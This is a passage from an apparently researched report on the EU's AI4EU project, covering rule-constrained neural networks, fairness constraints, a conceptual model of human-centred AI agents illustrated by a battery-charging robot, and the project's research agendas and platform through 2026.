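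With more lanes, checking one step at a time is not enough. Suppose a third lane, C, crosses both of the others. If A again takes the first four steps, B and C both need the fifth, which the crossing rule forbids. The program has to look ahead and give B or C a turn by the fourth step. With six lanes that all cross one another, no schedule can satisfy both rules, so somebody has to relax one. Constraint solvers, programs that search for solutions that meet a list of conditions, are good at finding such conflicts.

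If the program is correct, it guarantees that the commands it sends to the lights obey the rules, even if the network is terrible. But it guarantees nothing about the following:

- The scores: if a faulty sensor reports a queue on an empty road, that road may get most of the green time.
- The lights: a broken lamp can show the wrong colour after a correct command.
- Anything that nobody wrote down: a car from A may still be in the junction when B turns green, because neither rule requires a pause in between.

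### Putting rules into training

A filter on the output works for traffic lights because the program has data on every lane. It works less well for fairness between groups, because a program that checks one loan application at a time has no data on how the bank treats other applicants. Developers can instead include the rule in training, so that the network learns to follow it.

LYRICS, from the universities of Florence and Siena, is a tool for this. AI4EU lists a tutorial for it on the platform, and the LYRICS paper acknowledges the project's grant, which is better evidence that it counts as AI4EU research. In *LYRICS*, Marra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) used it to sort 3,312 scientific papers into six topics. One of their rules was that if a paper is about databases, the papers it cites are too.

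Training a network requires numbers, so LYRICS gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One of the formulas it offers for "if *x*, then *y*" is

truth = min(1, 1 − *x* + *y*)

If the network's confidence that a paper is about databases is 0.9 for the first paper and 0.4 for the paper it cites, the rule is true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5. LYRICS averages this degree over all pairs of papers and penalizes the shortfall from 1 in addition to the network's ordinary training errors. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the confidence for the cited paper or lowering it for the citing one.

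The rules raised accuracy from 60.1% to 67.4% when 10% of the papers had labels, and from 72.6% to 78.0% when 90% did. Part of this gain comes from extra information, because the ordinary network used only the words in each paper and LYRICS also used the citations. The best rival method in the comparison reached 77.6%, so the advantage over other good methods was small.

For fairness, Detassis, Lombardi and Milano (2020), in *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks*, developed a method with partial funding from AI4EU. They predicted incomes from 32,561 census records and measured discrimination by how far the predictions for each racial group differed from the overall pattern. They set the limit at 20% of the discrimination already in the data. The method alternates between a network and a constraint solver:

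1. The network trains on the real incomes.
2. If its predictions break the limit, the solver looks for new labels that respect it but stay close to both the real incomes and the network's predictions. If they respect the limit, the solver moves the labels back towards the real incomes as far as it can.
3. The network trains on the new labels, and the process returns to the second step, for 15 rounds in all.

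In symbols, when the limit is broken, the solver picks the labels *z* that respect the limit and minimise

*L*(*z*, real labels) + (1/*α*) · *L*(*z*, predictions)

where *L* measures how much two sets of labels differ and *α* sets how much the predictions count.

Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.1%. The violation score, which is 0 for a network within the limit, fell from more than 1 to 0.1. The loss of accuracy is worth it for anyone who cares about discrimination, but the simpler method of changing the labels once, without the repeated rounds, did better on these records, with 86.5% accuracy and an average violation of 0. The repeated rounds were more useful on some other datasets, where the limits were harder to meet.

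Unlike the traffic-light filter, this method offers no guarantees. The network may be unable to reproduce the solver's labels, and it may behave differently with new people. Its fairness score, where higher is worse, was about one and a half times as high on records it had not trained on as on the training records. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), which CORDIS also records under AI4EU, describes another method without guarantees. An authority writes logical rules about features of the world that the learning system may not observe, and the system learns to conform "as much as possible".

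### Whether large models still need rules

Experts usually have to write the rules by hand, and large learned models may make this work unnecessary. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) acknowledges that combined systems have had little market success and that language models are catching up in mathematics and logic. A large model trained on millions of papers probably doesn't need a handwritten rule stating that papers tend to cite others on the same topic.

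Mathematics supports the objection but also provides a good reply. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against the rules of logic. So learning was powerful enough to find the proofs, and a symbolic program checked that they were right.

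This suggests that rules remain most valuable as checks on what a model produces. If a traffic light makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, a model that gives two crossing lanes green at the same time only once in 10,000 decisions will still do so about twice a week. The crossing rule prevents every such error and takes one line of code, so it is worth including even when the model is usually right.

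Including rules in training is harder to justify, except where data are scarce. Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano (2020) tested this in *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks*, another paper in the EU's record of AI4EU. They trained networks to suggest the next number in a partly filled ten-by-ten Latin square, a grid in which no number appears twice in any row or column. With only 100 solved grids, a network trained with the rules did nearly as well as it did with 10,000, while one trained on examples alone did much worse. Ordinary constraint solvers already handle Latin squares very well, but Silvestri and colleagues argue that learning is still useful because past solutions, such as school timetables, can contain preferences that nobody has written down.

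Italy later used money from the EU's recovery fund to support a research line called Integrative AI within FAIR, a national AI programme. The part at FBK, a research institute in Trento, ran from January 2023 to April 2026 and aimed to provide "theoretical and experimental evidence" of the approach's advantages. This aim suggests that the advantages of combining methods were not yet established after AI4EU.

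Luciano Serafini, who led a work package there, had co-developed one of the two earlier methods on which LYRICS builds, and FBK's plan includes further work on that method. The plan also extends the research from single systems to societies of people and AI agents, including how an agent learns of a social rule and decides whether to adopt it. The agents in these studies can deliberately break the rules, which the traffic-light program is meant to prevent.

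## The joint agent model and the Strategic Research and Innovation Agenda

The five strands mostly worked on separate problems. AI4EU tried to bring them together through a theoretical model of a human-centred AI system and a Strategic Research and Innovation Agenda (SRIA).

### What makes an agent human-centred

*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, by Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, presented the model in December 2021, as the project was ending. The team of twelve included Saffiotti, who led AI4EU's research, and people from several of the project's strands. They wrote that human-centred AI had no clear definition and that the EU's ethics guidelines were too abstract to show engineers what to build. They wanted a description that a lawyer could follow without knowing how machine learning works and that an engineer could connect to the parts of a real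 system.

They call any robot or program an HCAI agent if it has AI components and interacts or collaborates with people. That would include a chatbot built to swindle pensioners, so they add further conditions:

- The agent works with people and does not compete with them.
- Its goals are explicit, harm nobody and do not conflict with the goals of the people around it.
- It protects privacy in what it observes and obeys the law in what it does.
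- People can always intervene, so the agent must be able to detect that someone wants it to stop.

The swindling chatbot fails most of these conditions, but the second is too strict. Serafini and colleagues give a mortgage decision as a clear case of an action that matters to people. A bank's agent has to refuse some applicants, and every refusal conflicts with the applicant's goal of getting a loan. If such a system can be human-centred, the condition must be weaker. It could require the agent to treat people's goals fairly, but "fairly" would then need a definition.

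### Five components and how they connect

The model divides the world into the agent, **Ag**, and its environment, **Env**, which includes the people. At any time *t*, each is in some state, written State(**Ag**)ₜ and State(**Env**)ₜ. The agent has direct access to its own state but can only learn about the environment through observations:

Obsₜ ~ Pr( · | State(**Env**)ₜ, State(**Ag**)ₜ)

Here Obsₜ is all the data that the agent's sensors deliver at time *t*, including requests from people. Pr is a probability distribution, the dot stands for any possible observation, and the bar means "given". According to the formula, the agent's observations depend on both states and partly on chance. A camera may show a cat clearly one moment and miss it the next, and a robot that faces the wall won't see the cat.

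The agent has a set of possible actions, *A*. Each action *a* has effects, Eff(*a*), which change the environment in a way that is directly relevant to people. The effects may be certain, or there may be several possible outcomes, with or without known probabilities. Thinking does not count as an action. For example, a bank's software that classifies an applicant as too risky acts only when it informs the applicant, because that changes what the applicant knows.

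A model is anything the agent uses to answer questions about the present or predict the future, and an inference engine queries it to turn observations into an action or a plan. Serafini and colleagues prefer to call a model's contents beliefs, since they may be wrong. The last two components are requirements, in which people specify how the agent should behave, and explanations, in which the agent gives people its reasons. These are defined in words but not in symbols, so the mathematics covers less than half of the joint agent model.

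One of the paper's examples is a household robot that plugs itself into its charging station. This may seem to affect nobody, but if it drains a battery that stores the home's solar power, the resident may be unable to cook dinner. Serafini and colleagues use the case only to discuss which actions are relevant to people, but it is easy to run through the whole model with some invented figures:

1. At 5 pm, the robot observes that its own battery is nearly empty and that the home battery holds 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh).
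2. Its model predicts that the resident will cook at seven and need 2 kWh.
3. A requirement states that the home battery must hold at least 2 kWh until dinner.
4. The robot can charge now or wait. Charging now would take 1.5 kWh and leave only 1.5, so it waits.
5. It explains to the resident that charging now would leave too little power for dinner. If she is eating out, she can tell it to charge anyway, which gives it a new observation.

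The table matches each component to the nearest strand. Serafini and colleagues explicitly make this connection only for verifiable AI, so the other matches are an interpretation.

| Component | In the example | Nearest strand |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Battery levels, the time, the resident's instructions | Physical; collaborative, for instructions |
| Actions | Charging now or waiting | Physical |
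| Requirements | At least 2 kWh until dinner | Verifiable |
| Explanations | Why the robot is waiting | Explainable |
| Models | The forecast of when the resident will cook | Integrative, if the agent combines several |

The match with integrative AI is fairly certain, because the paper lists LYRICS among its examples of hybrid models. A realistic robot would probably need such a hybrid, with logic for the battery rule, probabilities for whether the resident will eat at home, a neural network to predict her power use, and a planner to choose when to charge.

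Serafini and colleagues say that such parts have to work together in a "glass-box" way and that connecting them as black boxes is not enough, but they give no argument for this. The traffic-light program in AI4EU's own guide is a counterexample, since it enforces its rules using nothing from the neural network except its scores.

Collaborative AI fits the model least well. According to the project's guide, collaborators need to understand each other's roles and abilities. The robot has a model of the resident, but no component represents what the resident believes about the robot. If she wrongly assumes that it charges only at night, she may plan her evening accordingly.

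### Relevance, acceptance and a second robot

The robot in the example protects dinner only because somebody thought to account for it. Serafini and colleagues admit that relevance is hard to define formally, since an action can affect people through a long chain of causes. Yet they say that a system steering a satellite cannot count as human-centred, even though it may affect television viewers. This distinction seems wrong, because the robot's effect on dinner is also indirect, and a million people losing their television signal is surely worse than one cold meal. An engineer who followed the definition literally could leave out a system's most important effects.

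The definition of explanations has a similar problem. An explanation should represent the reason for a decision and be "intelligible, understandable and acceptable" to the person who receives it, but people may find a false reason more acceptable than the true one. A refused applicant would probably rather hear "your income is too low" than "the model marks down your neighbourhood". Serafini and colleagues add that an explanation can be independent of how the agent reached its decision, particularly for neural networks. Without a test on the model itself, like the one in LORE, this allows explanations that sound good but don't give the real reason.

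Requirements are the most precise of the three components that have no symbols. A formal requirement is an expression in mathematics or logic that leaves no ambiguity about whether an agent and its environment together satisfy it. The dinner rule is an example: for every time *t* before dinner, the battery level at *t* is at least 2 kWh. A program can easily check this against the meter, but guaranteeing it in advance is much harder because the environment includes a resident who may run the washing machine at six.

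Other requirements don't fit Serafini and colleagues' definition, which covers only how an agent behaves in its environment. They point out that people may also want to control how an agent reaches its decisions, for instance by demanding unbiased training data. They also accept that nobody knows how to express some requirements formally.

The model covers one agent among people, though that agent may consist of several programs that behave as a unit. Suppose instead that the resident buys a second robot from another company, and the home battery holds 4 kWh. If only one robot charges, 2.5 kWh remain, which is enough for dinner. If both see the full 4 kWh and start charging at once, only 1 kWh remains, although each followed the rule by its own calculation.

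The paper reports no experiment, and Serafini and colleagues call their account "certainly preliminary". A conceptual framework can be useful without an experiment, but this one has a practical purpose that researchers could test. When AI4EU's interviewers took the EU's checklist to organisations, each organisation interpreted the principles differently. Researchers could give several teams of engineers the same guideline and product, let half the teams use the model, and see whether those teams agree more closely on what to build than the others do.

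The paper's account of a model's life cycle is the part engineers could use most directly. People first choose the form of the model, then fill in its details by hand or through training, then query it for decisions, and finally test and maintain it. Serafini and colleagues stress the final stage because it lasts longest and exposes the model to many untrained people and unfamiliar data. For example, a bank that retrains its mortgage model might have to show the authorities that the new version still excludes certain behaviour.

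### An agenda for Europe or for a platform

AI4EU also planned to turn its research into advice on what Europe should do next. EOS, a European security industry association, listed a comprehensive Strategic Research and Innovation Agenda (SRIA) "for Europe" among the project's activities. The slides in AI4EU's *Building the European AI On-Demand Platform* (2019) showed the five research areas alongside a plan to contribute to that agenda.

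By November 2019, the plan was narrower. Michela Milano of the University of Bologna and Sonja Zillner of Siemens presented it in an online session. According to the European Commission's announcement, *The AI4EU Café will feature the next public web session* (2019), the agenda "should focus mainly on how the platform can contribute" to a vision for AI in Europe. The project had just released a Vision Document for discussion and planned to deliver the result in June 2020. But the final public summary on CORDIS, which covers the period up to December 2021, still describes an agenda on the future of the platform as "foreseen".

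An agenda for European research would have to recommend whether to spend more on, say, testing pedestrian detectors or explaining medical diagnoses. An agenda for a platform can leave that open and concentrate on who should run the catalogue and what it should contain.

The text of the SRIA is hard to find, and the available accounts of it do not list its priorities. A later roadmap analysed it, so some version existed by 2022. Barcelona Supercomputing Center states that the project's results "fed into" an agenda for Europe, but does not name the results. It is therefore unclear whether the SRIA made recommendations on explainable AI or any other strand, or what they were.

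The SRIA is easy to confuse with the similarly named *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda for an AI PPP* (2019), which was written for a planned partnership between the EU and industry. BDVA and euRobotics, the European associations for big data and robotics, issued it as a consultation version in June 2019. The third release, the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership's *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda* (2020), followed in September 2020. This agenda's priorities are not evidence of what AI4EU recommended.

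### What later agendas took over

The clearest link is to TAILOR, an EU-funded network for research on trustworthy AI. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden coordinated the network, which presented its roadmap in October 2022, according to AIhub's *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (2022).

A draft of TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, which covers 2022 to 2030, states that work on it began with an analysis of existing agendas, including AI4EU's and the partnership's. It names AI4EU's agenda once and credits no particular priority to it. The University of Bologna, where Milano worked, led the writing, so people may well have brought ideas from AI4EU's agenda, but the roadmap does not show which ones.

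There is better evidence that TAILOR's later agenda borrowed from AI4EU's published papers, at least on explainable AI. Its chapter on the subject repeats part of Giannotti and Pedreschi's 2019 definition word for word. It also cites GLocalX, which AI4EU helped to fund, and the journal version of LORE.

Most of the other overlaps show only similarity. TAILOR's roadmap has chapters on safety and robustness, on combining learning with reasoning, and on AI in social contexts, which resemble verifiable, integrative and collaborative AI. But many researchers outside AI4EU also worked on these subjects, and the roadmap explicitly builds on the expert group's seven requirements. Unlike AI4EU's list, it gives fairness, accountability and sustainability their own chapters. It has no chapter on physical AI, although robots appear among the applications.

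The roadmap also goes further than the HCAI agent on human control. An HCAI agent has to notice when someone wants to stop it, while TAILOR's long-term recommendations include agents that recognise when a decision is questionable or unethical and ask for human supervision themselves. Relying on this is riskier, because an agent with poor judgement may not recognise the decisions for which it most needs supervision.

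TAILOR first sent a questionnaire to the people in charge of its research, but received too few contributions to build a roadmap. It then held workshops, including three with a total of 180 experts from research, industry and politics. At the workshop on transport, participants suggested that a driverless car should be allowed to break traffic rules in an emergency, and noted that this would make the car much harder to certify. A formal requirement not to cross a solid line is simple, but adding an exception for emergencies requires defining an emergency.

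One chapter covers foundation models, which had no strand in AI4EU. Developers train these models on huge amounts of data for no specific task and then adapt them to many. TAILOR's roadmap stated that large language models could not perform "even very simple deductions" because they lacked a connection to formal knowledge. AlphaProof's results in 2024 showed that this judgement had soon gone out of date, although AlphaProof combined learning with formal logic, roughly as the roadmap had proposed.

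In September 2023, TAILOR and five other EU networks of research centres issued a joint agenda. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023) lists four earlier agendas that it complements, from AI4Media, ELISE, HumanE-AI and TAILOR, but not AI4EU's. AI4EU is connected to the joint agenda indirectly, through VISION, a project that coordinated the networks. According to CORDIS, TAILOR and ELISE led the work on the agenda with VISION's support. VISION's CORDIS description also says the project would build on AI4EU's efforts to make European AI research less fragmented, and names Thales and University College Cork as its links to AI4EU. These links show continuity in organisation more than in research priorities.

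According to the European Commission, the 2024 version of the joint agenda named nine research challenges and contributed to the roadmap of Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association. Adra's agenda covers 2025 to 2027, and Adra-e's *Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA* (2025) describes how it was developed. The January 2026 version, according to its text, succeeds the partnership's third release, so it descends directly from the agenda that BDVA and euRobotics started. Heintz, one of its editors, is another personal link to TAILOR. AI4EU's SRIA could have influenced Adra's agenda only through TAILOR and the joint agenda, and no document in that chain identifies a priority that came from AI4EU.

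### The platform after 2021

The project's closing figures are mostly about the platform. The final summary on CORDIS lists 89 catalogue assets, while the AI-on-Demand Platform's *AI4EU Held the Last General Assembly Closing an Ambitious European AI Project* (2021) reports more than 128, along with over 250 packaged models and over 400 registered and active users of the tool for building applications. Neither source explains the difference in the number of assets. Four hundred users, about five per member, is a modest total for a consortium of about 80 organisations.

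The CORDIS summary mentions the pilots, the mentoring of firms, the Ethical Observatory and the method for designing AI around values, but no findings from the five strands. CORDIS lists the project's papers separately, so this does not mean there were no findings. The omission is still odd, because some findings, such as GLocalX's five-rule imitation of a neural network, can easily be described in one sentence.

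AI4EU had planned a foundation to take over from the project. At the closing assembly in December 2021, the plan was for Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to host the platform and for related EU projects to ensure its future. A Horizon Europe call listed on CORDIS offered about EUR 9 million to maintain and develop the platform. EIT Digital reported that a consortium led by University College Cork had won EUR 9 million for a successor project, AI4Europe.

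The platform still exists in 2026. It now has separate tracks for researchers and businesses, according to EIT's *Europe's AI-on-Demand Platform*. In an article promoting it, the European Commission writes that "until recently" researchers had no widely used common gateway for sharing tools, data and computing power. The same article dates the platform's beginnings to 2019, so the Commission is in effect admitting that the early versions were not widely used.

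The five research headings outlasted the project. The platform's research page on AI4Europe still listed them as "priority areas" in May 2024, and the site still presented them as its focus in May 2025. Much of the wording was AI4EU's own, and the 2024 page directed readers to "the AI4EU platform" more than two years after that project had ended. This looks more like old text that nobody had replaced than a decision to continue the five strands. It is unclear whether the headings are still on the site in 2026.
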